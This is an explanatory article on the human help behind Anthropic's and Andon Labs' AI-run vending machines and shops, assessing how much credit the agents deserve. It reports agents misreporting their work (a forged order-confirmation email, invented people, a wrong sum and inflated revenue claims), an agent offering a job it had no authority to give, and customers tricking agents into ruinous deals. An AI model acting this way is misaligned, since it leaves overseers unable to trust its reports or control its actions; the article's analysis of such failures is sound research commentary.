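# Human labor and intervention in AI-run vending machines and shops

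## How an AI-run shop works and where people come in

An AI-run shop is a retail business managed by a language model, which chooses what to stock, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. Since early 2025, two San Francisco companies, the AI developer Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, have run several such businesses as experiments. They began with a small fridge in Anthropic's office and went on to machines in other offices and a newsroom, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

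People helped run all of these businesses. They carried the goods, paid the suppliers, talked the software out of bad deals and rewrote its instructions after failures. Most of that work is missing from the profits, balances or successes that the operators and the press report. How far to lower those results to account for human help depends on what one wants to learn from them.

An agent is a language model that runs for a long time, uses tools and takes actions toward a goal without a person prompting it at each step. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, notes and links to other agents.

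### One sale, from request to delivery

The simplest case is the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the company's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, it consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A sale starts when an Anthropic employee messages Claudius, the AI agent, on the workplace chat service Slack and asks for something the fridge does not hold, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. Claudius then searches the web for a supplier, decides on a price and replies. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the experiment's second phase, describes two tools that Anthropic added for that phase. A browser let the agent check prices and delivery dates on suppliers' own sites, and a tool for creating payment links let it collect the customer's money before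 ordering.

In the first trial, Claudius tried to order goods by emailing a wholesaler, but its email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs, whose staff also restocked the fridge, played the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius. Elsewhere, Andon Labs had people review outgoing emails. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company stopped one message in which a vending agent tried to license language-processing algorithms from MIT.

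A person also pays the supplier. In the second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface from the agent "to ensure it always checked with a human before making purchases". Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that customers paid by card and the agent saw the sum in its "bank account", which was an entry in Andon Labs' database. Staff looked at any big purchase. Backlund called them lenient, but said they would not spend $6,000 on a metal cube that a customer had tricked the agent into trying to buy.

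When the goods arrive, a person receives and shelves them. Andon Labs employees occasionally visited Anthropic's office to do this. When the Wall Street Journal tried a machine in its newsroom, the columnist Joanna Stern did it herself. Her article, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet with no sensors or door locks. A person had to log the contents as well as load them, because the agent had no other way to track its stock.

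Finally, the customer takes the item and pays at the touch screen, where the checkout system charges the price the agent has set. This step depends on the customer's honesty. People at Andon Labs handled refunds by hand.

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' later San Francisco store, needed less human help with money than Claudius did but far more with physical work. The news site Observer reported that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that Luna hired contractors through the listings site Yelp. Luna could therefore make payments without waiting for a person. But a street shop needs people on the floor all day, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

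### Eight kinds of help

An ordinary sale involves physical work, stand-ins and approval. Other kinds of help come after something has gone wrong, or continue in the background for as long as the business exists. The examples below all use one imaginary office shop that sells ginger beer.

- Physical work is human handling of goods and premises: collecting, stocking, inspecting, serving, cleaning. An office assistant carries two crates of ginger beer up from reception and fills the fridge.
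- A stand-in is a person or firm that plays a part the agent takes to be an independent party. The agent asks "Northside Drinks" for a quote, and an engineer on the project writes the answer.
- Approval is a human check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The agent requests ten crates, and nothing happens until a supervisor clicks "yes".
- Correction means that a person tells the agent it is wrong, after which the agent itself changes course. A customer remarks that the ginger beer sells below cost, and the agent raises the price.
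- Takeover means that a person overrides the agent or reverses what it did. The agent keeps the low price, so an engineer changes it in the checkout system.
- A reset restores money, stock, memory or settings so that a trial can start again or go on. After a week of giveaways the operators put the balance back to $500.
- Redesign changes the model, instructions or tools during a trial in response to failures. The operators add a rule against selling anything below cost.
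- Legal cover means that a human or company acts as tenant, employer, permit holder or account holder for the agent. The operator signs the lease for the room where the fridge stands.

The roles people play can overlap. A partner in the experiment who stands in for a wholesaler can decline an absurd order, and so also serves as a check on what the AI buys. Customers can help as well as staff. Andon Labs found that its agents kept to their purpose better when someone reminded them of the profit goal, and it said that both its employees and well-meaning customers had done this.

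The time a person spends helping is also a poor measure of how much the help matters. Approving a routine order takes seconds and changes nothing, but the same step may take no longer when it prevents a bad order. In another case from Andon Labs' August 2025 report, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a human still controlled the final purchasing step.

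### Three senses of "hidden"

Operators never disclose some of the human help. The best protection against this is an intervention log, a dated record of every human action in a trial that notes the type of action, how long it took and what would have happened without it. Anthropic's two reports and Andon Labs' August 2025 report contain no such log. A Hacker News commenter asked for logs of human and AI decisions at the San Francisco store. The store's agent, Luna, replied in *On Running a Real Business* that most of its daily decisions "happen without human input" and listed several orders that no human had approved beforehand.

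Luna's post is an agent's account of itself, and agents have been wrong about how much human help they get. Andon Labs found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had described in detail a script that filled Amazon shopping carts and left only the last click to a person, but the agent had no such tool. The post therefore doesn't establish how much help the store receives, though a missing log doesn't prove that the store gets secret help.

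Anthropic and Andon Labs disclose other human help but don't quantify it. Anthropic wrote that its second-phase agents "still needed a great deal of human support", and published charts of their profits but no figure for the hours of support. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention", but did not say what the intervention cost. The first office shop was a partial exception, because Claudius's instructions mentioned an hourly fee for physical labor, so some of that work could be recorded as an expense. But questions to Andon Labs were free, and the published instructions listed no fee for approvals, corrections or the engineering of the scaffold.

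Press coverage can also leave out human help. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, an article for Fortune, described the premise of the office shop as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". Claudius's instructions had named human restockers from the outset. Lichtenberg later explained that having no human "decision-makers" does not mean having no human bodies, but this still leaves out the people who approved purchases and stepped in when the agents went wrong. Headlines are shorter and can omit workers even when the article mentions them. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* opens with staff on shift, and Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) mentions a human staff member directly below its headline.

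Most of the known human help in these trials is either uncounted or left out of later accounts. This is usually a result of incomplete counting, not deceit. Anthropic told its readers, though not the agent, that the wholesaler was fake. It also told them that the email tool sent nothing and that the payment interface was missing. A company trying to pass off human work as Claude's would be unlikely to disclose these facts.

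### The two companies and their trials

Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded Andon Labs in 2023 as Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's profile *Andon Labs*, which lists AI labs as the company's main customers. Backlund joined later, and Fröberg has since stepped down as chief executive. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted the company into its winter 2024 batch. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* gives the company's motto as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves what the software does.

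The founders argue that agents will become so much faster than people that companies will lose any incentive to keep a person checking their work. They want to put agents in charge of small businesses now, so that they can find out what goes wrong and build controls before that happens. But in August 2025 Andon Labs said it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until models and controls were robust enough.

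Andon Labs has reasons both to show that the agents are capable and to find their faults. Anthropic was an early paying customer for its tests of dangerous capabilities, and Andon Labs pitched the office machine to Anthropic, as the founders recounted in another podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*. The firm that stocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler was therefore also selling services to the developer of the model under test. It also uses the trials to recruit. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* advertises the office machine as "a huge hit", though the first trial lost money. Backlund told Observer that dwelling on failures hides how capable the agents are, "and that's what we want to show". But Petersson treats a failure as information about how far off full automation is, and a company that sells evaluations has reason to find faults.

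Anthropic develops and sells Claude, the model behind most of these agents, and gains commercially if Claude looks fit to run a business. Its stated research reason for the first trial was that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention. It also has a safety reason to watch, since an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human help would be a new kind of actor in economic and political life. Yet Anthropic wrote in its first report that it would not hire Claudius. An admission against the company's commercial interest deserves more trust than a founder's praise at a conference.

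| Trial | Dates | Agent and model | People's regular part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's office shop, San Francisco | Spring 2025, about a month; report in June 2025 | Claudius (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Andon Labs staff restock and act as wholesaler |
| Second phase, in San Francisco, New York and London | Report on 18 December 2025 | Claudius and two further agents (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) | Staff check purchases, deliver and stack shelves |
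| Wall Street Journal newsroom | Three weeks from mid-November 2025 | Claudius (Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5), later with a second agent as its boss | A journalist receives, stocks and logs goods |
| Fortune newsroom | Shortly before a conference in June 2026 | Vendo | About 25 editors and reporters place orders and test it |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Open since April 2026 | Luna (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Two full-time employees run the shop floor |
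| Andon Café, Stockholm | Open since mid-April 2026 | Mona (Google's Gemini) | Baristas make and serve the coffee |

The café's details come from Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), and Business Today dates the agent's start to 18 April. The table omits several office machines. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven at AI and related companies, including Elon Musk's xAI. Their sales totaled a little over $14,000.

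### Three questions to ask of a result

Petersson's remark to Fortune about the office vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better", is a claim about how well the agent manages. Human help with physical work hardly counts against this claim, since many human managers do no physical work either. Corrections and takeovers count heavily against it, as does a person's refusal to approve a ruinous order, because in those cases a person supplied the judgment being tested. Redesign is harder to assess. Better instructions and tools help human managers too, but an agent that engineers have to rework after each new failure has not yet been shown to manage the business capably.

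When an owner works out whether the business is profitable, every hour of human work counts as a cost, whether it went into lifting boxes or arguing with the agent. Legal cover is also a cost. Andon Labs formally employs the two workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay regardless of the shop's sales.

It is unclear whether the agent could run a shop without willing helpers. This question is the closest to the safety concern about agents that earn money on their own, and Backlund has said the vending work grew out of a plan to test whether a model could gather resources over long periods. Most helpers in these trials wanted the experiment to continue. Claudius tried a couple of times to get Andon Labs fired as its restocking firm, but the staff stayed. When the podcast's host asked what the agent would do if the staff went on strike, Backlund thought it "could definitely figure it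 out". Luna's hiring of contractors gives his view some support, because they were strangers working for pay. But Luna found them using a card that Andon Labs had supplied, for premises that Andon Labs had leased.

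## What Anthropic reported about its first office shop in 2025

Anthropic published its report on the first office shop on 27 June 2025, about ten weeks after the period it covers. The company's chart of the shop's value runs from 13 March to 17 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic told TIME, which saw the research before publication, that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over those five weeks.

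Claudius lost a little over $200. Although uncounted human help did not turn a failure into a success, it matters because it affects how large the loss really was, and because Anthropic drew hopeful conclusions about future agents from a shop that people had partly run.

### What Claudius decided and what it could not do

Claudius chose what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop an item, and how to answer customers. It could change prices in the checkout system on its own. Anthropic also told it that it could sell things other than ordinary office snacks.

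Claudius could not handle goods, and the tools Anthropic listed include no camera and no way to pay a supplier. The shop's full history would not have fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so Claudius kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow.

Anthropic published an excerpt from the instructions. They said that Claudius owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The machine could hold about ten products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each product, and the instructions warned against ordering much more than that. The only item about human workers said that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

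Under these terms, Claudius had to pay to have someone look inside the fridge but could ask for free whether an order was sensible. Anthropic does not say how often Claudius did either.

Near the end of the report, Anthropic describes the experiment as one in which "humans were instructed about what to order and stock by an AI system". This is more accurate than calling the shop autonomous, because Claudius managed people who worked for the firm that had built the experiment.

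Petersson told the Latent Space podcast that Andon Labs looked for space in Anthropic's office because vandals would probably have targeted a machine in a public place. The published instructions don't mention rent, although the simulated version of the business includes a daily fee for its site. One of the podcast's hosts, who saw the shop in June, remembered a security camera for checking that customers had paid.

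### Andon Labs as the unseen wholesaler

When Claudius emailed a wholesaler, the message went to Andon Labs. The Decoder describes a diagram in Anthropic's report that shows retailers delivering the products and Andon Labs handling the inventory. Claudius could not write to or pay those retailers, so a person must have placed the orders. Anthropic does not say who chose the retailer when several sold the same product.

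Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that the emails were "intercepted and reviewed before making contact with the outside world", which suggests that some were sent after review. But Anthropic wrote that the tool could not send real emails. Anthropic's account is safer to rely on for the first month because the company ran the trial. People at Andon Labs did review outgoing emails on at least one of its machines, but the known example involves an agent running on a later model.

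Andon Labs stood in for the wholesaler, so the trial didn't test whether Claudius could persuade a stranger to sell to it. Anthropic counted finding suppliers among Claudius's successes, and gave the example of a request for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, for which the agent quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. That search was real, but an actual wholesaler might ignore an email from an unknown buyer, insist on a business account or a minimum order, deliver late, or raise its price on noticing that the buyer never haggles. Andon Labs had little reason to do any of this because it wanted the experiment to run.

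The arrangement may also have made the shop look worse than it was. Anthropic does not say whether Andon Labs passed the goods on at cost or added a mark-up. If Andon Labs bought from ordinary retailers and charged Claudius what it paid, the agent faced higher costs than a vending company that buys in bulk, and those costs were partly responsible for its thin margins.

### How the shop lost money

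The shop's value fell most steeply because of cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius ordered around 40, according to TIME, and sold most of them at a loss because it had quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost.

The cubes also give a clue about how closely people checked orders. Backlund said on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that staff were "now" always involved when an agent wanted to make a big purchase, but he did not say when this began. Someone had to obtain the 40 cubes for Claudius, so either nobody was checking for bad deals in the first month or somebody saw this one and allowed it. Either way, the operators did not protect the shop's profit from Claudius's decisions, which makes the loss a more believable measure of how it managed the shop.

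Anthropic describes most of the other failures in a sentence or two. The table lists what Anthropic reported about people's attempts to fix them.

| Failure | What people did | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had invented | Anthropic does not say | The error lasted "for a time" |
| A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind | Anthropic reports no objection | Anthropic reports no sale |
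| Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | Anthropic reports no objection | The shop's value fell more steeply than at any other time |
| Claudius charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where it was free | A customer pointed this out | Claudius did not change course |
| Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers | An employee questioned the policy | Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days |
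| Claudius gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube | Anthropic reports no objection | Anthropic does not say |

Only the discount policy counts as a correction, because Claudius changed course there. It did so only after the first objection and some further discussion, and the change did not last.

The reason is probably that Claudius went along with whoever was talking to it, which also made it easy to exploit. An agent like that will accept good advice, then drop it when the next customer asks for a discount. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's project team, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had received a discount code and the speaker hadn't. Backlund found that Claude usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more.

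Customers caused much of the damage, and the two founders disagreed on The Cognitive Revolution about whether ordinary customers would do the same. Petersson thought the AI companies' offices were probably less realistic than the simulation, because an ordinary customer would not know that a language model ran the machine and would not try to fool it. Backlund replied that people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with. Petersson seems right about a plain snack machine, where Claudius would probably have lost less. But Claudius took special orders by chat, and a shop that does so has to cope with customers who push for a better deal.

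Customers also helped Claudius. An employee suggested that it take pre-orders for unusual items instead of just responding to requests, and Claudius then announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Anthropic listed this among the things Claudius did well, under adapting to users. Claudius deserves credit for acting on the idea, but a human manager would normally be expected to think of it. Anthropic attributed only one price rise to high demand, on Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95, and did not report that anyone had prompted it.

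### The "Sarah" episode

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

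By the next morning, Claudius was presenting itself as human. It told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. In response, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

People had now told the agent the truth twice without bringing it back to normal. Petersson recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that it became defensive and insisted even more strongly that it was a real person. Backlund saw this as part of a pattern. On another occasion, Claude claimed to have met a friend at an international snack conference, and when employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at their office, it invented the further detail that the two had only chatted briefly.

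Backlund also described how staff caught an agent claiming to have placed an order that it had not. When they asked to see the confirmation, the agent wrote itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to them. He did not say which machine this happened on. Because an agent like this can fake a confirmation, the person overseeing it has to check with the supplier, which takes more work.

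The founders and Anthropic give different accounts of how the "Sarah" episode began. Backlund said that Claudius wrote to him in formal business language, while he sent very short replies because they were on Slack. Claudius complained that he was unprofessional and declared their business relationship over. Petersson believed that Claudius first claimed to be human in this exchange and then carried the claim into its conversations with customers.

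The setup may have contributed to the quarrel. Anthropic admitted that Claudius had discovered aspects of it that were "somewhat deceptive", such as that the agent was communicating through Slack when it had been told it was using email. Backlund's curt replies would look normal in a chat but rude in answer to a formal letter. Anthropic said it did not understand what had triggered the confusion, and one case can't show whether the setup was to blame. Still, a person who plays a part for an agent can affect its behavior as well as keep the shop supplied, and here the effect may have been bad.

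The accounts of the recovery differ too. Anthropic wrote that Claudius eventually realized it was April Fool's Day. According to Petersson, a person who had become uncomfortable asked whether the whole thing was an April 1 joke, and Claudius took up the idea. If Petersson's memory is right, the remark that helped most was not an attempt to fix the agent. Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. There it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a prank, to believe it was human. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

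Petersson said that the episode lasted more than 36 hours and that the agent had "reset itself". Neither account mentions anyone wiping its memory, restoring earlier settings or taking over the shop. The owner of a real business would be unlikely to leave such a manager in charge for that long, but doing so made the trial a better experiment because Anthropic and Andon Labs saw what the agent did when explanations failed.

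### What the report leaves out

Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs employees came to the office "periodically" to restock, but did not give the number of visits or hours. The hourly fee is left blank in the published instructions, and Anthropic did not say whether it subtracted the fee from the shop's net value. The shop's loss was small enough that ten hours of unbilled work at $20 an hour would roughly double it.

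The report also does not count how often people corrected Claudius. It describes four times when someone told Claudius that it was wrong: the Coke Zero, the employee discount, "Sarah" and the promised deliveries. Anthropic introduced the discount case as an example, so there were probably others. The report does not estimate how long people spent answering emails as the wholesaler, buying the goods from real retailers or building the tools.

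Andon Labs' own publications do little to fill these gaps. In its August 2025 safety report, the company wrote that it might help its agents "with ordering and physical tasks, such as restocking, for a fee". By then it could therefore charge for ordering, but it named no rate. It also reported on seven machines together, so readers cannot separate out the first month.

In their interview on The Cognitive Revolution, dated 16 August 2025, the founders gave no hours or fee for the shop. Backlund said Andon Labs' business model was to work with AI labs so that they could see how their models behaved in a real setting, so the staff's wages probably came from that work and not from drink sales. The shop may actually have been billed the hourly fee, or the fee may have been only a figure in the instructions, meant to make Claudius think before asking for help.

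### Would better tools have helped?

Anthropic thought that many of Claudius's mistakes very likely happened because it needed a better scaffold, with more careful instructions and easier-to-use business tools. It suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to grant requests, and proposed stronger instructions and regular reflection on how the business was doing. It also suggested better search and software for tracking customers. In the longer term, developers might train a model by rewarding sound business decisions. On this basis, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", despite the shop's loss.

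Some of the failures fit this diagnosis. Software that showed the purchase price next to every quote would probably have prevented many of the losses on the cubes, and a fixed payment link would have prevented the use of an invented Venmo account. The Irn-Bru offer is harder to blame on the tools, because Claudius had a working web search and a customer had offered $100 for a product sold online for $15. With the Coke Zero, it didn't need to search because a customer had told it what was wrong.

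Anthropic based its argument on its experience in other fields, where better instructions and tools had quickly improved its models' performance. The first trial could not test this argument, because Claudius ran the shop with only one set of tools. The remedy would also require engineers to study each failure and build something to prevent it. By the time the report appeared, Andon Labs had given Claudius more advanced tools.

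## What Anthropic reported about the second phase

During 2025, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and tightened its instructions. In its December report, Anthropic wrote that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The agents still relied on people to deliver goods, stack shelves and resolve problems with customers, so the profits came from a shop that agents and people ran together. Because Anthropic made several changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

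### The new setup and its results

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model specifically to run a shop, and it added no new defenses against customers who tried to trick the agent. But it rebuilt much of the scaffold, giving Claudius a database for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also set itself reminders and collect feedback through online forms.

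Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the manager, set Claudius sales targets and approved or denied its requests to treat customers leniently. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls. The shop, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", also grew from one fridge to four machines, with two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

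The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the chart of weekly results in Anthropic's report. The shop made heavy losses in April and May 2025, which continued after the five weeks covered in Anthropic's first report. From October to December it made a profit every week. The chart combines all the locations, so it doesn't show whether the original fridge ever covered its costs.

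In November 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic told CBS News that the shop "has lost quite a bit of money". This is compatible with the chart, because a few good weeks in the autumn may not have repaid the spring's losses. Graham said that a member of his team had tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised a discount. The shop had lost about the same amount in the whole first trial.

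According to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's figures, stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%, while the shop lost 50% on every hat with its own brand name. Anthropic wrote that it was not entirely sure why the hats sold so cheaply. Joking about the shop's expansion abroad, it also admitted that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

### Who paid for the goods and who moved them

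Claudius could pick a supplier and prepare an order, but a person still had to approve the purchase and pay for it. If that person rejected overpriced or absurd orders instead of simply paying for whatever Claudius chose, some of the good judgment behind the profits was human. Anthropic did not report how many orders people refused or altered.

The missing count matters because some employees tried to exploit the shop by asking to buy gold bars below market value so they could pocket the difference. One such sale could have wiped out the earnings on many snacks. Anthropic did not say whether an agent or a person refused these requests.

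Claudius's orders were checked less strictly at the Wall Street Journal. It needed approval to order at first but could later make single purchases of up to $80 by itself, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's article.

Andon Labs continued to stock the fridges and shelves. Anthropic thanked Keir Bradwell and Allison Lattanzio for doing the same "in their respective offices", presumably New York and London. In the first trial, Anthropic had told Claudius that physical labor carried an hourly fee. The December report mentions no fee for anyone, so the shop may not have been charged for this work.

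Andon Labs also bought a laser etcher so that it could put logos on the tungsten cubes itself. The Decoder wrote that the cubes became profitable after this purchase. Anthropic reported only that Clothius found a way to make money on some types of cube but not others, and that the etcher made this "markedly easier". Andon Labs was putting equipment and labor into a product that had caused the shop's steepest losses. Anthropic did not say what the machine cost, whether the shop paid for it, or whether an agent had suggested buying it.

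It is less clear whether Andon Labs still stood in for the wholesaler, as Anthropic said it had in the first trial. The Decoder describes a new diagram of the business that shows Andon Labs as the logistics partner, separate from the wholesalers. This suggests that real suppliers had taken over at least part of the wholesaler's role. But a person still had to approve and pay for the goods, so the diagram does not show that Claudius could deal with a supplier alone.

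### Onions, a security guard and "Big Mihir"

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of the price range it had found. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would then pay the engineer the difference if the real price was above 65 cents, or the engineer would pay the shop if it was below.

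The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without handling any, and the published terms include no fee for taking that risk. At 80 cents a pound, the top of the range, it would have owed $60. More seriously, another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States, and Seymour Cash canceled the plan and apologized.

Most human managers would not know about this law either, but a person running an office fridge would probably wonder why the shop was trading in onion prices and might ask someone before agreeing. Neither agent did. A colleague who happened to see the conversation and know the law corrected them, but the owner of another shop could hardly count on that.

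Claudius needed correcting again after an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it could not identify them. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down and added that the manager would have had to approve the job anyway.

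In both cases the agent backed down as soon as someone objected. This was an improvement on the first trial, when Claudius did not back down over the Coke Zero. But an agent that backs down easily will also accept false claims, as the vote on the manager's name showed.

Anthropic had let employees suggest names for the new manager agent, and one named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius that their whole part of the organization had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. The employee then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash.

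The Decoder wrote that Claudius had stripped control from the actual chief executive. Anthropic described the agent Seymour Cash as already lined up for the role, so it may not have started the job when the mix-up happened. In either case this was a takeover by the overseers, because they overrode Claudius's announcement instead of persuading Claudius to retract it.

In the onion and "Big Mihir" episodes, some employees caused the trouble and others fixed it. An ordinary office might have produced neither the tricks nor the rescues, so the shop would not necessarily have failed without the people who stepped in. Its customers made the job harder than normal and its overseers made it easier, but Anthropic did not try to work out which effect was larger.

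### Whether the manager agent reduced the need for people

A second agent that caught the first one's mistakes could take over some of human supervisors' work. Graham presented Seymour Cash to CBS News as a solution to the employees' scams, and said the two agents negotiated until they agreed on a price to offer the customer.

After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its manager.

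One likely reason is that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour Cash was prone to the same errors as the agent it was meant to check. Seymour Cash itself wrote the terms of the onion contract, for example. A human supervisor would bring different knowledge and weaknesses.

The manager, Seymour Cash, also created work for people. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and someone had to rewrite the instructions to stop this. The confusion over "Big Mihir" arose only because the business was getting a manager. Anthropic does not report that the manager made any human task unnecessary.

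### A wrong sum in the manager's message

Anthropic printed one of Seymour Cash's messages to Claudius as an example of the agent's management style. In it, Seymour Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and compared the total so far, $2,649.20, with the third-quarter target of $15,000. It gave the gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

The error is only $63.55, and the agent was right that the shop had reached 17.7% of its target. The stated gap would be correct for a total of $2,712.75, so Seymour Cash may have combined numbers from two different times, or it may just have subtracted wrongly. A reader who saw only the gap could not have noticed either mistake.

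Other claims in the agents' messages were much further from the truth. In one overnight conversation, Seymour Cash announced that the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The machines Anthropic describes were on two continents. A person would easily see that this message was exaggerated, but might well believe the one about the sales target because it gives its figures to the cent.

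For this reason, someone needs to audit an agent's figures before anyone reports them as results. The auditor should compare the sales total with customers' payment records, and the costs with suppliers' receipts. Someone also has to count the stock, because the agent's inventory may list things that are no longer in the fridge. Anthropic did not say whether its profit chart came from such records or from the agents' own accounts. The wrong sum doesn't show that the chart is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask which source Anthropic used.

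The audit would also have to check profit. Seymour Cash celebrated revenue in its message, and a shop can raise revenue by selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. The same message banned any price with a margin below 50%. The branded hats sold at a loss, so this rule either came after them or was not followed.

### Why the newer model cannot take all the credit

Anthropic had predicted that better tools would fix many of Claudius's mistakes. The later profits fit this prediction, but they are also consistent with Sonnet 4.5 being a better manager than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic could have separated these two effects by giving the old model the new tools in one office and the new model the old tools in another. Instead, it kept changing the setup and wrote that there was no clean break between the phases.

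Anthropic's explanation of the improvement emphasizes procedure. In the first trial, Claudius tended to answer a request at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it look up both before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and Anthropic counted this among its most effective changes. This part of the improvement came from redesign by people, who had studied the failures and written the procedure. Anthropic also thanked two colleagues for sales advice, but did not say what the advice was or whether it went to the agents or the engineers.

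The Decoder went further, claiming in a heading that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether this is true. Sonnet 3.7 might have ignored the new procedure or misused the new tools, in which case the structure helped only because the model had also improved. Anthropic's view that procedure mattered is an impression, but it deserves some trust because the company's staff watched the shop every day.

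The shop's products and locations had also changed. Clothius added custom goods, many of which earned a decent profit, and the machines in New York and London reached customers who had not been able to use the first fridge. These changes could have raised total profit even if Claudius had handled every sale as before.

The customers also changed their behavior, and Anthropic admitted that it helped when employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Many moved on to other tricks at first, but after some months these became less frequent too, and an AI-run shop in the office came to seem normal. The fall in discounts could therefore mean that Claudius had learned to refuse requests, or that fewer people were asking. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the number of requests and the number of discounts, but Anthropic published only the percentage fall.

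Anthropic seems to have recognized the problem, because it took both the old and new setups to the Wall Street Journal, where customers had not yet lost interest.

### "No human input"

Fortune's June 2026 article, in which Lichtenberg used the phrase "no human input", appears to be the latest substantial account of the office machines. It has no new profit figures. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona*, a description of the conference session on the same machines, refers to models operating "without human oversight".

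Anthropic's report contradicts both phrases, because a person had to approve each purchase, which is oversight, and an employee explained the law on onion contracts, which is input. The "great deal of human support" that Anthropic had acknowledged six months earlier included help with difficult customers as well as deliveries and shelves. The arrangement may have changed by June 2026, but Lichtenberg was describing the premise of the original experiment.

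Petersson's narrower claim, that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", is partly right. In the second phase, agents chose most of the stock, set prices, answered customers and designed the merchandise.

But people decided whether to pay for each order and who would be chief executive, and they rewrote the rules for quoting a price. Andon Labs decided to buy the laser etcher. In an ordinary company, a manager or an owner would do these things, so even the narrower claim is too strong for the office machines in 2025.

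Petersson also told Lichtenberg that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". This matches the steady profits from October and Anthropic's observation that employees had lost interest in tricking the agents, which would have made the business both more boring and more profitable.

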